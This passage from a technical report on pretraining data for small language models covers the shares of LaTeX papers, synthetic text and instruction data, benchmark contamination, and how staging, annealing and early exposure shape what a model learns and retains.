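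Making LaTeX papers about 1% of the mixture is a reasonable hedge for a model that might have to write or edit scientific documents. In a budget of 100 billion tokens, that is 1 billion, less than a twentieth of the LaTeX papers in the Olmo 3 pool, so no paper has to be repeated. As with other domains, the first percent is likely to help most, and it displaces little web text. A share of this size also makes sense if the builder plans to fine-tune the model on papers later, or if the other sources have lost their formulas. No experiment here tested 1% against zero, so this recommendation is a judgement.

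LaTeX papers are probably a waste of tokens if the aim is to raise GSM8K or MATH scores. A builder who has set aside 5% of the mixture for mathematics should fill it with explanatory web pages and worked solutions, and make room for any LaTeX papers elsewhere in the mixture.

Papers are also a poor way to give the smallest models scientific knowledge. Most findings appear in only a few papers, and the experiments with invented biographies showed that small models fail to learn facts that appear too rarely. The evidence that scientific text improves knowledge comes from models with at least 3 billion parameters, trained on cleaned and rewritten text. At that size, a builder who wants a model to answer scientific questions has good reason to make scientific text well over 1% of the mixture, if it is processed in the same way.

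## Synthetic text and instruction data

Developers can generate synthetic text on any subject and in any style, as much as their budget allows, so it is an obvious remedy when good pages or worked problems run short. Published results differ on how much synthetic text a small model should get, partly because the term covers very different kinds of text.

### Four kinds of text from one web page

Suppose a crawl contains this forum post: "Day 9 and my sourdough starter smells like nail polish remover. Fed it twice a day instead of once and it was fine by the weekend. CLICK HERE for flour deals!!!" A language model could turn it into any of the following.

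| Kind | Result |
|---|---|
| Rephrased web text | On its ninth day, a sourdough starter began to smell of nail polish remover. Its owner fed it twice a day instead of once, and by the weekend it had recovered. |
| Question-and-answer rewrite | What did the starter smell of on day nine? Nail polish remover. What did the owner change? The number of feedings, from one a day to two. |
| Generated textbook | Chapter 4: Feeding. The yeast and bacteria in a starter live on sugars from the flour. When these run low, the starter may give off a sharp smell. Exercise: explain why a warm kitchen makes this more likely. |
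| Instruction and response | My sourdough starter smells of nail polish remover. How do I fix it? Try feeding it twice a day instead of once. One baker's starter recovered by the weekend. |

The rephrased text and the question-and-answer rewrite use only facts from the post. The textbook passage adds an explanation based on the generating model's training data, and this explanation may be wrong. The instruction pair opens with a request like one a user might type, and the pair makes sense without the post.

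In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) published their prompts for the first three kinds. To rephrase a page, they gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, up to 2,000 tokens of the page and asked for a full Wikipedia-style article with the same content. For question-and-answer text, they asked for a list of pairs covering everything on the page. They then discarded outputs that were far too short or too long.

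The model wrote textbooks in two steps. It first took a page and wrote an outline for a ten-chapter book aimed at schoolchildren, college students, experts or the general public. It then wrote each chapter, with exercises, from the outline alone, so most of the detail had to come from the model rather than the original page.

Instruction pairs need realistic requests as well as answers. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) started from real queries in search logs, forums and chat records. A small model replaced the specifics in each query with blanks, which produced about 18 million templates, such as a request to convert a file from one format to another. For each web page, a search model found six templates that the page could fill and answer. A 3-billion-parameter model then filled in the blanks and wrote the answers, copying at least 80% of each answer from the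 page. A judge model graded the pairs from 1 to 5, and *FineInstructions* kept those that scored 4 or more.

### A best share near 30%

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared the models by their loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 kinds of ordinary English text, excluding code and mathematics. The real text in every mixture came from Common Crawl, without quality filtering.

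In the main runs, synthetic text made up 0, 33, 67 or 100% of the tokens. Models trained only on rephrased pages or question-and-answer text did no better than models trained only on the crawl, and those trained only on synthetic textbooks did clearly worse. At larger budgets, models trained on a mixture with one third rephrased text reached the same loss as crawl-only models 5 to 10 times faster. Raising the share to two thirds made little difference. A mixture with one third textbooks did better than the crawl alone only after about 20 billion tokens, and one with two thirds remained worse.

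The team then searched for the best share more closely by training about 400 more models, each with up to 1 billion parameters, on 1 to 50 billion tokens.

| Kind of synthetic text | Best share |
|---|---|
| Rephrased web text | about 30% at every scale |
| Question-and-answer rewrites | about 50% in small runs, falling towards 30% in larger ones |
| Generated textbooks | often under 5% in small runs, rising with scale |

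The 30% figure is approximate. The shares listed for this search include 20% and 50% but nothing in between, so the team must have interpolated or relied partly on the 33% runs. Because 33% and 67% gave similar results, a builder who picks 20% or 40% instead probably loses little.

These shares apply only to mixtures of web and synthetic text. In a mixture with 70% web text, replacing 30% of the web text with rephrased text would make rephrased text 21% of the whole budget.

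Using an unfiltered crawl probably exaggerates the benefit of rephrasing. Rephrasing removes menus, advertisements and broken sentences, and a good filter already discards many pages full of them. Both the gain and the best share of rephrased text could be smaller when compared against a filtered dataset such as FineWeb-Edu or DCLM. The study also measured only loss, so the speed-up may not carry over to benchmark scores.

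Synthetic text does not seem to help because it resembles the test text. Kang and colleagues found that the crawl matched the test sets most closely in word frequencies and had the widest vocabulary, yet the mixtures performed better.

### Why other experiments used different shares

*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) compares the company's own rephrasing method, BeyondWeb, with several alternatives. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in the result. The comparison mixtures contained 40% synthetic text and 60% RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection, and the scores are averages over 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reading and common sense.

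| Training data | 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama only | 50.7 | 53.5 |
| With question-and-answer rewrites | 52.5 | 55.3 |
| With Cosmopedia (generated textbooks, posts and stories) | 52.2 | 55.8 |
| With Nemotron-CC's best synthetic text | 54.3 | 58.8 |
| BeyondWeb | 57.4 | 60.8 |

At 1 billion parameters, the gain over RedPajama ranges from 1.5 to 6.7 points depending on the recipe. Some of BeyondWeb's lead comes from its source pages, because it rephrased a high-quality selection from DCLM, while the question-and-answer rewrites came from ordinary RedPajama pages. The 40% share was fixed in advance, so the experiment does not show that 40% is best.

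Differences in training length and evaluation may explain why Cosmopedia helped despite the advice to keep textbooks under 5%. The Cosmopedia runs were much longer than those in the search by Kang and colleagues, who also saw textbooks become more useful with scale. Textbooks explain school science, and the 1-billion-parameter model gained 6.9 points from Cosmopedia on the easier part of ARC. A test of loss on legal opinions and film subtitles would not capture that gain. Cosmopedia was also at a disadvantage because it holds only 27 billion tokens, so filling 40% of a trillion-token budget took about 15 passes.

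*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes a way to generate synthetic pretraining data without a stronger model. The method finds pairs of similar documents in the training set, such as a research paper and code that implements it. It then trains the model to write the second document given the first, and uses the trained model to write new documents for pretraining. The models had a training budget of 1 trillion tokens but only 50 billion distinct real tokens.

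Yang used test runs to choose how much synthetic text to include, settling on 12.5% of the training budget for a 3-billion-parameter model and 25% for a 6-billion-parameter model. Compared with repeating the real text 20 times, adding synthetic text raised average accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks by 0.8 points for the smaller model and 1.3 points for the larger one. Training on 482 billion distinct real tokens would have raised each model's accuracy by roughly twice as much.

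Yang suggests that the larger model had more capacity to exploit synthetic text. However, each model trained on text from a generator of its own size, and the larger generator made factual errors in 6.5% of its documents, compared with 8.7% for the smaller one. Better text could therefore account for some of the increase.

Kang and colleagues found the opposite tendency, with larger models tolerating slightly less synthetic text. The difference may lie in what the synthetic text replaced. In their runs it displaced fresh web pages, but in Yang's it displaced pages the model had already seen many times. By the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, a token on its twentieth pass is worth about

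$$e^{-19/15} \approx 0.28$$

of a fresh one, so even mediocre new text can be an improvement. Larger models also get less out of repetition, as Chai and Xiong found, which would raise the best synthetic share as the model grows.

By that reasoning, Yang's shares should all be above 30%, but 12.5% is well below that. The most likely reason is the weak generator. Mistral-7B was larger than any model that Kang and colleagues trained on its output, and its text could add knowledge from outside the crawl. Yang's generator was trained on the same 50 billion tokens as the model that used its output. Yang's 3-billion-parameter model used 37.5% synthetic text in a shorter run with 10 billion real tokens and a budget of 200 billion. Real text was scarcer in that run, so the model could benefit more from new text.

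### Instruction data as pretraining text

Instruction data is usually used in post-training, but several teams have moved large amounts of it into pretraining. Patel and colleagues went furthest and trained models of 1.8 billion parameters on instruction pairs alone. They compared these with models trained on the original pages or on other synthetic versions of them, training each model on 300 billion tokens. They tested the models on MixEval, which draws its questions from existing benchmarks, and MT-Bench-101, which contains open-ended requests. Another language model graded the answers to both.

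| Training data | MixEval | MixEval, hard questions | MT-Bench-101 (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original web pages | 24.0 | 17.1 | 3.5 |
| Rephrased pages | 22.8 | 18.4 | 3.6 |
| Question-and-answer text | 27.1 | 18.9 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-CC's synthetic mix | 24.5 | 16.7 | 3.6 |
| FineInstructions | 33.0 | 21.8 | 3.9 |

FineInstructions led on every test. The comparison with question-and-answer text is the most informative, because both models were trained on answering questions. FineInstructions' 5.9-point lead over that text on MixEval suggests that realistic, self-contained requests are better training material than questions tied to a page. Patel and colleagues concede that the model is probably worse at predicting ordinary text, which they did not measure. They also tested no mixtures with raw pages, so the experiment does not show what share of instruction data is best.

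MixtureVitae, by Nguyen and colleagues, is a corpus of 422 billion tokens built mostly from openly licensed text. They report that 177.2 billion tokens (42%) are reasoning and instruction data, and only 34.5 billion (8%) are raw web text. The table compares models of 1.7 billion parameters, with scores in percent. Comma is the training mixture based on the Common Pile.

| Model or training data | Tokens | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP | IFEval |
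|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixtureVitae | 300 billion | 53 | 32 | 38 | 19 |
| Comma | 300 billion | 6 | 13 | 22 | 19 |
| DCLM | 300 billion | 2 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| SmolLM2 | 11 trillion | 31 | 1 | 35 | 18 |
| SmolLM2 after instruction tuning | 11 trillion | 37 | 28 | 37 | 28 |

The model trained on MixtureVitae solved more GSM8K problems than the instruction-tuned SmolLM2, after training on less than 3% as many tokens. However, it averaged 56% on 11 mostly language-based tests, compared with 59% for DCLM and 57% for FineWeb-Edu. Despite the large amount of instruction data in its training set, it also scored no higher than Comma on IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions about form.

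The instruction data accounts for nearly all of the gain in mathematics. In shorter runs of 100 billion tokens, Nguyen and colleagues removed one part of the corpus at a time. The GSM8K score was 47% with the full mixture, 41% without the web text and 3% without the instruction and reasoning data.

Kodama and Oda (2026), in *Comprehensive Study of Bilingual and Multi-category Instruction Pre-training*, tested different shares of instruction data on four models of 1 to 1.8 billion parameters. Three were existing open models, and they had pretrained the fourth for the study. They trained each model further on mixtures of raw text and instruction data in English and Japanese. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended requests, rose most between 0 and 20% instruction data and levelled off at around 80%. These shares apply to an extra phase after ordinary pretraining. A model trained from scratch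 on 80% instruction data would have far less raw text to learn from.

Kodama and Oda then gave every model the same fine-tuning to see which skills it could still change. Programming ability depended mostly on the earlier phase, while mathematics and reasoning kept improving during fine-tuning. The English part of the fine-tuning data contained six times as many tokens of code as of mathematics, so a shortage of code does not explain the difference. However, the whole set contained only about 400 million tokens, and a larger one might improve programming more.

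### Training on synthetic text alone

The strongest case for abandoning raw web text is SYNTH, a corpus of nearly 80 billion tokens that the AI company Pleias describes in *It's All Training* (2026). Its source material, tiny by pretraining standards, is 58,698 Wikipedia articles, mostly from a list of articles that Wikipedia's editors consider vital, plus a few thousand pages of practical knowledge such as recipes.

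A fine-tuned version of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model writes about 100 questions on one passage from an article. Random settings determine each question's type, difficulty, language and style, as well as the kind of user asking and the kind of answer it should get. A search then finds a related passage, and a second model uses both passages to write an answer with a short reasoning trace. One question in five has a false premise or no clear answer, so that a model trained on the data learns to correct the user or admit uncertainty.

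Other parts of the corpus contain exercises in editing, creative writing, answering multiple-choice questions and answering from supplied documents. For arithmetic, a program puts new numbers into about 3,000 templates and recalculates the solutions.

Pleias trained dense models of 56, 321 and 594 million parameters, with no separate instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. It also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 1 billion active parameters. The SYNTH models trailed Qwen3-0.6B by 4.7 points on 22 multiple-choice tests and by 0.7 points on eight open-ended ones. Pleias trained the 594-million-parameter model on 158 billion tokens, compared with about 36 trillion for Qwen3.

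In a controlled test from the same paper, Pleias trained the same architecture on English Wikipedia and, separately, on educational PDFs. Neither model could produce valid multiple-choice answers until it had further training on conversations and practice questions. Even after that, the SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones.

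This result is impressive for a corpus with so few sources, but neither baseline is a mixture that a model builder would normally choose. One was Wikipedia repeated for about 17 passes, and the other contained only PDFs. A fairer comparison would have used FineWeb-Edu or DCLM combined with mathematics and a substantial share of instruction data. SYNTH also has no pipeline for generating code, so it cannot replace a general mixture if users may want the model to write programs.

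### Lost facts and narrow style

A model trained on synthetic text can learn only the facts that its sources and generator supply. Pleias tested this by prompting models for information on 500 subjects from the SYNTH articles and checking each claim against Wikipedia. Of the claims that Wikipedia could confirm or refute, 79.3% were correct for the 594-million-parameter SYNTH model and 65.7% for Qwen3-0.6B. The choice of subjects favoured the SYNTH model because its training data covered all of them.

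On 600 articles outside SYNTH's sources, the mixture-of-experts version declined to answer 67% of the time. When it did answer, its accuracy fell from 82% to 62%. A web-trained model with the same number of active parameters declined 7% of the time and was 81% accurate. Training on SYNTH seems to have made the model decline when it lacks the knowledge to answer, which is valuable, but its knowledge has much larger gaps than the web-trained model's.

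Language models overuse certain phrasings and common ideas, so a model trained on their output may also lose the rarer ones. Researchers call the extreme form of this loss model collapse, in which each generation of models trains on the previous one's text and quality steadily declines. Kang and colleagues saw no such decline with rephrased text, though models trained on synthetic textbooks showed some of the predicted symptoms. They studied only one generation, so their results do not rule out damage over several.

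Builders can counter this by varying the requests. The SYNTH team found that a single model with rotating instructions kept returning to a few kinds of question, so the team added the random settings. Patel and colleagues used 4.3 million different templates for about 1.08 billion instructions, and no template supplied more than 0.09% of them. DatologyAI found that variety matters most in long runs, where a model would otherwise see the same few formats for hundreds of billions of tokens. It also found that only 2.7% of web text is conversational and that adding more conversation helps, but the benefit soon levels off.

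### Inherited errors and generation cost

Rewriting can introduce mistakes even when the source is correct. One sample that Kang and colleagues published comes from an advertisement for a car part with 100% more cooling area than the stock unit. The rewrite contains a question about the stock unit's cooling area, with the nonsensical answer "100% more cooling area than the stock unit". A filter that checks only length would keep this sample.

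Error rates depend heavily on the method. In Yang's 200-billion-token experiment, 15.1% of the synthetic documents contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of real ones. Keeping the generated text closer to a source reduces the risk of errors. In a separate experiment, Yang had GPT-4 discuss people and ideas from a set of articles and stories, then checked 150 of its sentences by hand. The source supported 94% of the factual sentences. Copying answers from the page, as FineInstructions does, makes invented claims even less likely, although it also reproduces any errors on the page.

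Generation can cost more than training. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and generating a token takes about two. If a model with $G$ parameters writes a share $s$ of the training data for a model with $N$ parameters, and no synthetic text repeats, then

$$\frac{\text{cost of generation}}{\text{cost of training}} \approx \frac{2G \times s}{6N} = \frac{sG}{3N}$$

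If an 8-billion-parameter model generates 30% of the training tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model, generation takes 0.8 times as much computation as the whole training run. Processing the source pages could double that. SYNTH's reported saving in training tokens doesn't count the computation used for generation. If a 12-billion-parameter model generated the whole corpus, that took more than three times as much computation as training the 594-million-parameter model.

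Smaller generators cost less, and there is little reason to pay for a very large one to rephrase web pages. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models of three sizes rewrite the same pages, then trained 1-billion-parameter models on the results. Text from the 8-billion-parameter generator worked better than text from the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion one brought no further gain and did worse at plain rephrasing. DatologyAI saw only a marginal improvement from 3 to 8 billion. Most small teams can avoid the cost of generation by downloading a public collection such as SYNTH, MixtureVitae, FineInstructions or Nemotron-CC.

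### Contamination and familiar test formats

Synthetic and instruction data can raise benchmark scores without improving a model's general ability. The clearest example is contamination, where test questions end up in the training data. Nguyen and colleagues searched MixtureVitae for sequences of 13 words or word pieces that also appeared in benchmarks. After they removed the affected questions from the tests, the GSM8K score rose from 53% to 54% and the MBPP score stayed at 38%. They also retrained the model without the sources responsible for most of the overlap, and its performance hardly changed.

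Copied test questions therefore do not explain the gain. But MixtureVitae includes GSM8K's training questions and MetaMathQA, a collection of rewritten training questions from GSM8K and MATH. Using these is legitimate, and a search for exact matches with the test questions would not flag them. They give the model extensive practice at the kind of word problem GSM8K contains, and it has probably learned to solve such problems. That is a real skill, but the gap between 53% and DCLM's 2% is a poor measure of general reasoning.

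Answer formats can distort scores even more. In the MixtureVitae comparison, the base version of SmolLM2 solved 35% of MBPP problems but only 1% of HumanEval problems, although both benchmarks ask for short Python functions. Instruction tuning raised the HumanEval score to 28% and barely changed the MBPP score. The base model could evidently program, so its HumanEval answers were most likely in the wrong format.

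The same problem affects MMLU, whose multiple-choice format is hard for small models. MixtureVitae contains a large set of older language tasks that Nguyen and colleagues recast as multiple-choice questions, and SYNTH also includes multiple-choice practice. Some of MixtureVitae's early lead on MMLU may come from familiarity with the format. In the SYNTH comparison, the rival models trained on only about 100 million tokens of multiple-choice practice per pass, over three passes, and still scored 24.0 and 25.6% on MMLU. Excluding MMLU barely changed the average gap, but the other multiple-choice tests pose a similar difficulty.

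FineInstructions has a similar problem. Patel and colleagues matched the format of the questions to each model's training, except for the model trained on raw web pages, which had no matching format. That model had to answer prompts with "Instruction" and "Answer" labels that it had rarely or never seen. Briefly instruction-tuning all the models in the same way would have shown how much of the gap remained.

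Kodama and Oda did include that step, and models with more instruction data in the earlier phase still scored higher afterwards. Familiarity with the format therefore does not explain all of the benefit. However, their main test consisted of chatbot requests, which closely resemble the training data.

### What a hedger gains from it

Instruction data suits a builder who doesn't know how people will use the model, because a single collection can cover programming, mathematics, reasoning and general requests. Kodama and Oda found that moderate changes in the balance between these categories had little effect. When they started with equal quarters and raised any one category to half of the instruction data, the average English or Japanese score changed by at most about 0.3 points out of 10. Using only general instructions lowered the English score by 0.6 to 0.8 points in all four models. Reasoning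 was the only category that, used alone, scored close to the balanced mix.

For a general small model with plenty of fresh web text, it is reasonable to replace 20 to 30% of the web portion with rephrased pages, and to keep generated textbooks to a few percent. If good real text would otherwise repeat more than about ten times, a larger synthetic share makes sense. The evidence does not support a single best share of instruction data for training from scratch. Builders who plan no post-training have the most to gain from a large share, because their model would otherwise be almost unable to solve word problems or respond to requests.

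Raw web text should still make up most of the web portion. It supplies the minor subjects and unusual phrasings that generators tend to drop, and it doesn't have to be generated. SYNTH lists mixing its corpus with ordinary text as future work, partly because a purely synthetic corpus forces the builder to design every behaviour the model needs, including when to refuse.

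## When each domain enters training, and the recipes builders have published

GPT-3 and the early Llama models were trained on one fixed mixture, but most builders now divide pretraining into stages and change each domain's share from one stage to the next. In NVIDIA's *Stage 0*, the pretraining guide for its Nemotron 3 Nano model, a new phase is just a new list of sampling weights.

Deciding what each list should contain is harder. Saving the best data for last tends to raise a model's scores at the end of pretraining, while including a little of a skill's data early seems to help the model keep that skill through later training.

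### Why late data counts for more

Later updates partly overwrite earlier ones. In a simplified model of a single weight $w$, the text at step $t$ pulls the weight a fraction $a_t$ of the way towards a target $x_t$:

$$w_t = (1-a_t)\,w_{t-1} + a_t x_t$$

The fraction $a_t$ grows with the learning rate and with how strongly the text at that step depends on this weight. After the last step $T$, the influence of the text from step $t$ is

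$$a_t \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} (1-a_s)$$

If $a_t$ stays at 0.01, text from 100 steps before the end counts 37% as much as the last text, and text from 1,000 steps before the end has almost no effect. But builders usually lower the learning rate towards zero, so the last steps also hardly move the weight. If $a_t$ falls evenly from 0.01 to zero over the last 1,000 steps, text from about 316 steps before the end has the most influence. Those 1,000 steps together determine about 99% of the weight's final value.

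A real model has millions or billions of weights, and training on text that doesn't depend on a particular weight ($a_s = 0$) leaves that weight unchanged. What the model learns early can therefore last for the whole run if no later text changes the weights that store it.

Scarcity is the other main reason to change the mixture during training. Suppose a builder has 10 billion tokens of excellent mathematics and a training budget of 1 trillion tokens. One pass through the mathematics makes up 1% of the mixture if the builder spreads it over the whole run, and 10% if the builder saves it for the last 100 billion tokens. Four passes within those last 100 billion tokens make up 40%.

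Training in stages also lets a team adjust the data mixture partway through. When SmolLM2 fell short of its targets in code and mathematics, Hugging Face built the FineMath and Stack-Edu datasets and added them during the run.

### Annealing, step by step

Annealing is the last part of pretraining, in which the learning rate falls towards zero. For SmolLM3, the rate rose during the first 2,000 steps, stayed constant for most of the run, and then fell linearly to zero over the last 10%. Because the rate is constant for so long, a team can take a copy of a checkpoint from the middle of the run, anneal it on new data and test the result while the main run continues.

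To choose data for SmolLM3's later stages, Hugging Face took a checkpoint at about 7 trillion tokens and trained copies on another 50 billion. The mixture for testing MegaMath, for example, was 60% MegaMath and 40% the ordinary mixture. Mathematics then made up about 61% of the tokens, compared with 10% in the stage that followed. Such a test can show that a dataset is worth adding, but it provides little evidence about the right share.

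These tests need a control, because lowering the learning rate improves a model even if the data stays the same. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes a control copy of the model that kept the ordinary mixture and other copies in which a better web dataset supplied 30% of the tokens. The largest gain came from DCLM-edu, which consists of DCLM pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated as educational.

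A builder can also improve the data late in training without changing each domain's share of the mixture. *IMU-1* (2026) tightens the quality filters between its first two training stages, raising the minimum score from 2.75 to 3.2 for web pages, from 3.75 to 4.1 for Python files and from 3.7 to 4.1 for FineMath.

### NVIDIA's two-phase test

NVIDIA ran the clearest early test of data order. In *Maximize Your Data's Potential*, Feng, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens, and in most runs they switched mixtures about 70% of the way through. In their best recipe, web crawl fell from 59% to 31% of the mixture at the switch, mathematics rose from 2.9% to 24%, and code stayed at 20%. Books, papers, multilingual text and other collections made up the rest.

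They also trained a model on the same data in random order, which separates the effect of order from the effect of each source's share. They trained a third model on every source in proportion to the source's size.

| Training data | MMLU | GSM8K | Code | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 49.8 | 19.6 | 25.0 | 45.2 |
| Chosen shares, random order | 56.5 | 30.9 | 35.6 | 51.1 |
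| Chosen shares, two phases | 56.3 | 40.3 | 38.3 | 52.9 |

Choosing better mixture shares raised the average by about 6 points, and ordering the data added 1.7. Ordering added 9.5 points on GSM8K, nearly as much as the shares did, but made no real difference on MMLU.

The exact shares in the second phase made little difference. The team combined two first-phase mixtures with five second-phase mixtures, which ranged from 24 to 29% mathematics, 20 to 29% code and 31 to 40% web crawl. The ten averages all fell between 51.7 and 52.3, a spread that changing the random seed alone could produce.

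Repetition mattered more. When the team extended the run to 1.7 trillion tokens without new data, limiting sources such as mathematics to eight passes raised the average score from 53.3 to 54.5. All these models were larger than the small models this report covers, and the team tested them before fine-tuning.

### Midtraining, and when to start it

"Midtraining" has no settled meaning. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, use it for any phase between general pretraining and fine-tuning that mixes specialised data with general text. They report that such phases have taken up 2 to 20% of training. Hugging Face's model announcement, *SmolLM3* (2025), uses the word for two phases that came after annealing. One used 100 billion tokens to teach the model to handle longer documents, and the other used about 140 billion tokens of worked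 reasoning.

Liu, Neubig and Xiong trained models of 70 to 410 million parameters on 128 billion tokens, starting with C4, a cleaned web crawl. Partway through, they began mixing in specialised data. They then fine-tuned each model on several tasks and compared it with a model that had continued on C4 alone.

Pretraining data that matched the fine-tuning task helped most. A 20% share of code lowered the largest model's post-fine-tuning loss on Python from 2.264 to 2.091, and a 12% share of mathematics lowered its loss on GSM8K from 0.956 to 0.918. A 5% share of general instruction data had almost no effect. But code entered after a tenth of the run, mathematics after a third, and the instruction data only after two thirds, so its late start may partly explain why it helped less.

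The paper also reports that midtraining reduces forgetting, measured by the loss on C4 after fine-tuning. The effect is clear for code, where midtraining lowered the largest model's loss from 5.058 to 4.611. For mathematics, it lowered the loss in the two smaller models but raised it from 4.937 to 5.038 in the largest.

The most useful result for planning a mixture is that introducing code earlier lowered Python loss more. For the 160-million-parameter model, a 20% share of code starting 12 billion tokens into training gave a loss of 2.205. Starting at 105 billion gave 2.374, barely better than the 2.382 without any code. The paper concludes that timing matters more than share, but the early start also gave the model about 23 billion tokens of code, compared with less than 5 billion for the late one.

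Two other tests suggest that the amount of code is only part of the explanation. When code was introduced at 105 billion tokens, raising its share from 10 to 80% gave the model eight times as much code but had only a modest effect. Another model trained on nothing but code from 83 billion tokens onward, so it saw about twice as much code as the model that began early. It still had a higher Python loss, at 2.283, and predicted web text worse than the early model.

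The learning rate was already low by 105 billion tokens, which may be why late data had so little effect. The earliest start was not always best, since the 70-million-parameter model did better when code entered at 42 billion tokens than at 12 billion.

### Early exposure and forgetting

Training on a new task can erase skills a model already has, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Hugging Face found a mild case in SmolLM3, whose performance on long documents had dropped. The team traced the drop mainly to the reasoning phase and recovered the lost performance by averaging weights, with 90% from the later models and 10% from an earlier checkpoint that was good at long documents.

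Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, looked for a way to prevent such losses during pretraining. Their main experiments had three steps:

1. Pretrain a 135-million-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens of C4, with or without some text about music.
2. Train it further on the music text alone.
3. Fine-tune it on 200 million tokens of chemistry text, then measure how much it has forgotten about music.

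The music collection contained 30, 150 or 300 million tokens, so one full pass during pretraining used only 0.3 to 3% of the token budget.

In the first test, the second step continued until the music loss stopped improving. Models with and without early exposure to music then predicted music text about equally well. The benefit of early exposure appeared only after the third step, the chemistry training, when the models that had seen more music in pretraining had a lower loss on music text.

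In the second test, every model saw each music document exactly once, either in pretraining or in the second step. Moving more music into pretraining raised the music loss before the chemistry training and lowered it afterwards. The paper says the best split for retention lies between all and none of the music in pretraining, but it also says the final loss falls consistently as the pretraining share rises, which would make putting all of it there the best choice. Under either description, including some music in pretraining was better than including none.

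The benefit also appeared with instruction data in place of music or chemistry, across many training settings, and in models with 1 billion parameters. Two additions to the second step helped further: replay, which mixes in 1% of general text, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. In the larger model, replay did less to protect the music or instruction skills.

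To explain the result, the paper analyses a two-layer linear network. In its simplest form, the strength of a feature is the product $uv$ of two weights, one in each layer. If $L$ is the loss as a function of that product, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = v\,L'(uv), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = u\,L'(uv)$$

When both weights are zero, both gradients are zero, so training cannot create the feature. A model pretrained without music must then learn music by changing features that general text also uses, and the chemistry training changes those features again.

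If music makes up a share $\alpha$ of the mixture, a feature of strength $\beta$ has an effective strength of $\alpha\beta$. The model learns the feature once this effective strength passes a threshold, so a small share is enough if the feature is strong. Chemistry text doesn't use the feature, so training on it doesn't change the feature, like the weight with $a_s = 0$ earlier.

Real networks start from small random weights, so their features are never stuck at exactly zero. The theory also assumes that the later task never uses the specialised features, which is less plausible for code and mathematics than for music and chemistry.

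*Mix Early, Forget Less* reports the same benefit when the relevant data makes up a few percent of pretraining. Its experiments are very similar, including the tests of replay and dropout. The two papers may describe the same project, so counting them as one piece of evidence is safer. The experiments by Feng, Ghosal and colleagues measured loss rather than solved problems, never repeated the early data, and did not test reinforcement learning, which many builders use after pretraining.

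### A small early share as a hedge

The cases for late data and early exposure rest mostly on tests at different stages of training. Feng, Prabhumoye and colleagues tested their models as soon as pretraining ended, when the models had just seen the late mathematics data. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues tested theirs after two more rounds of training. A builder who cares about performance at both stages can include a few percent of a domain from the start and raise its share at the end of pretraining.

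This is useful for anyone who releases a model without knowing how others will fine-tune it. An early share of code may help the model keep its programming ability if somebody later fine-tunes it for, say, customer support, and including the code early does little harm otherwise.

The two aims conflict when the model can see each document only once, because text used early is no longer available for annealing. Repetition mostly removes the conflict, since up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text. With 2 billion tokens of good mathematics and a budget of 100 billion, a builder could spread one pass over the first 80 billion tokens, a share of 2.5%. Three more passes would fill 30% of the last 20 billion, and mathematics would make up 8% of the whole run. No experiment here tested this plan.

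Early exposure is more likely to protect general skills than rare facts, which a small model may not learn at all from such a low share.

### Mixtures that builders have disclosed

The table lists shares by stage for five open models. The Marin figures come from *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. The two models from 2026 are Mellum2, described in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), and LilMoo, a compact Hindi model described in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026). SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters, while Olmo 3 and Marin are too large to count as small models. A dash marks a figure that these sources don't give.

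| Model and stage | Tokens | Web and general text | Code | Mathematics | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, stage 1 | 8 trillion | 85% | 12% | 3% | |
| SmolLM3, stage 2 | 2 trillion | 75% | 15% | 10% | |
| SmolLM3, stage 3 | 1.1 trillion | 63% | 24% | 13% | |
| Olmo 3, main mixture | 5.9 trillion | 76.1% | 6.9% | 2.6% | 13.6% academic PDFs, 0.9% LaTeX papers |
| Marin, phase 1 | – | 92.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% | |
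| Mellum2, phase 1 | – | about 70% | 23% | 6% | |
| Mellum2, phase 2 | – | – | 42% | – | |
| Mellum2, phase 3 | – | – | 59% | – | |
| LilMoo, stage 1 | 144 billion | 76%, mostly Hindi | none | 12% | 12% reasoning data |

Some of these figures differ between published sources. For SmolLM3's first stage, Hugging Face's training guide gives 75% English web text, 12% multilingual text, 10% code and 3% mathematics. The announcement gives 85% web text, including multilingual text, and 12% code.

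The difference most likely comes from how each source defines code. The announcement counts StackExchange questions, GitHub issues and notebooks as code, while the guide lists StackExchange beside Wikipedia as an addition to the web text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* also gives 12.0% for code. It splits the 85% into 79.8% web text and 5.2% other text, which suggests that its figures come from the released configuration. So 12% is probably right for everything related to code, and the share of program files alone must be lower.

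For Olmo 3, the same paper lists 7.1% code, 3.4% mathematics and 12.6% PDFs. These are the shares of the smaller experimental version mentioned earlier. The mathematics figure seems to include the LaTeX papers. After the main mixture, Olmo 3 trained on the largely synthetic Dolmino Mix.

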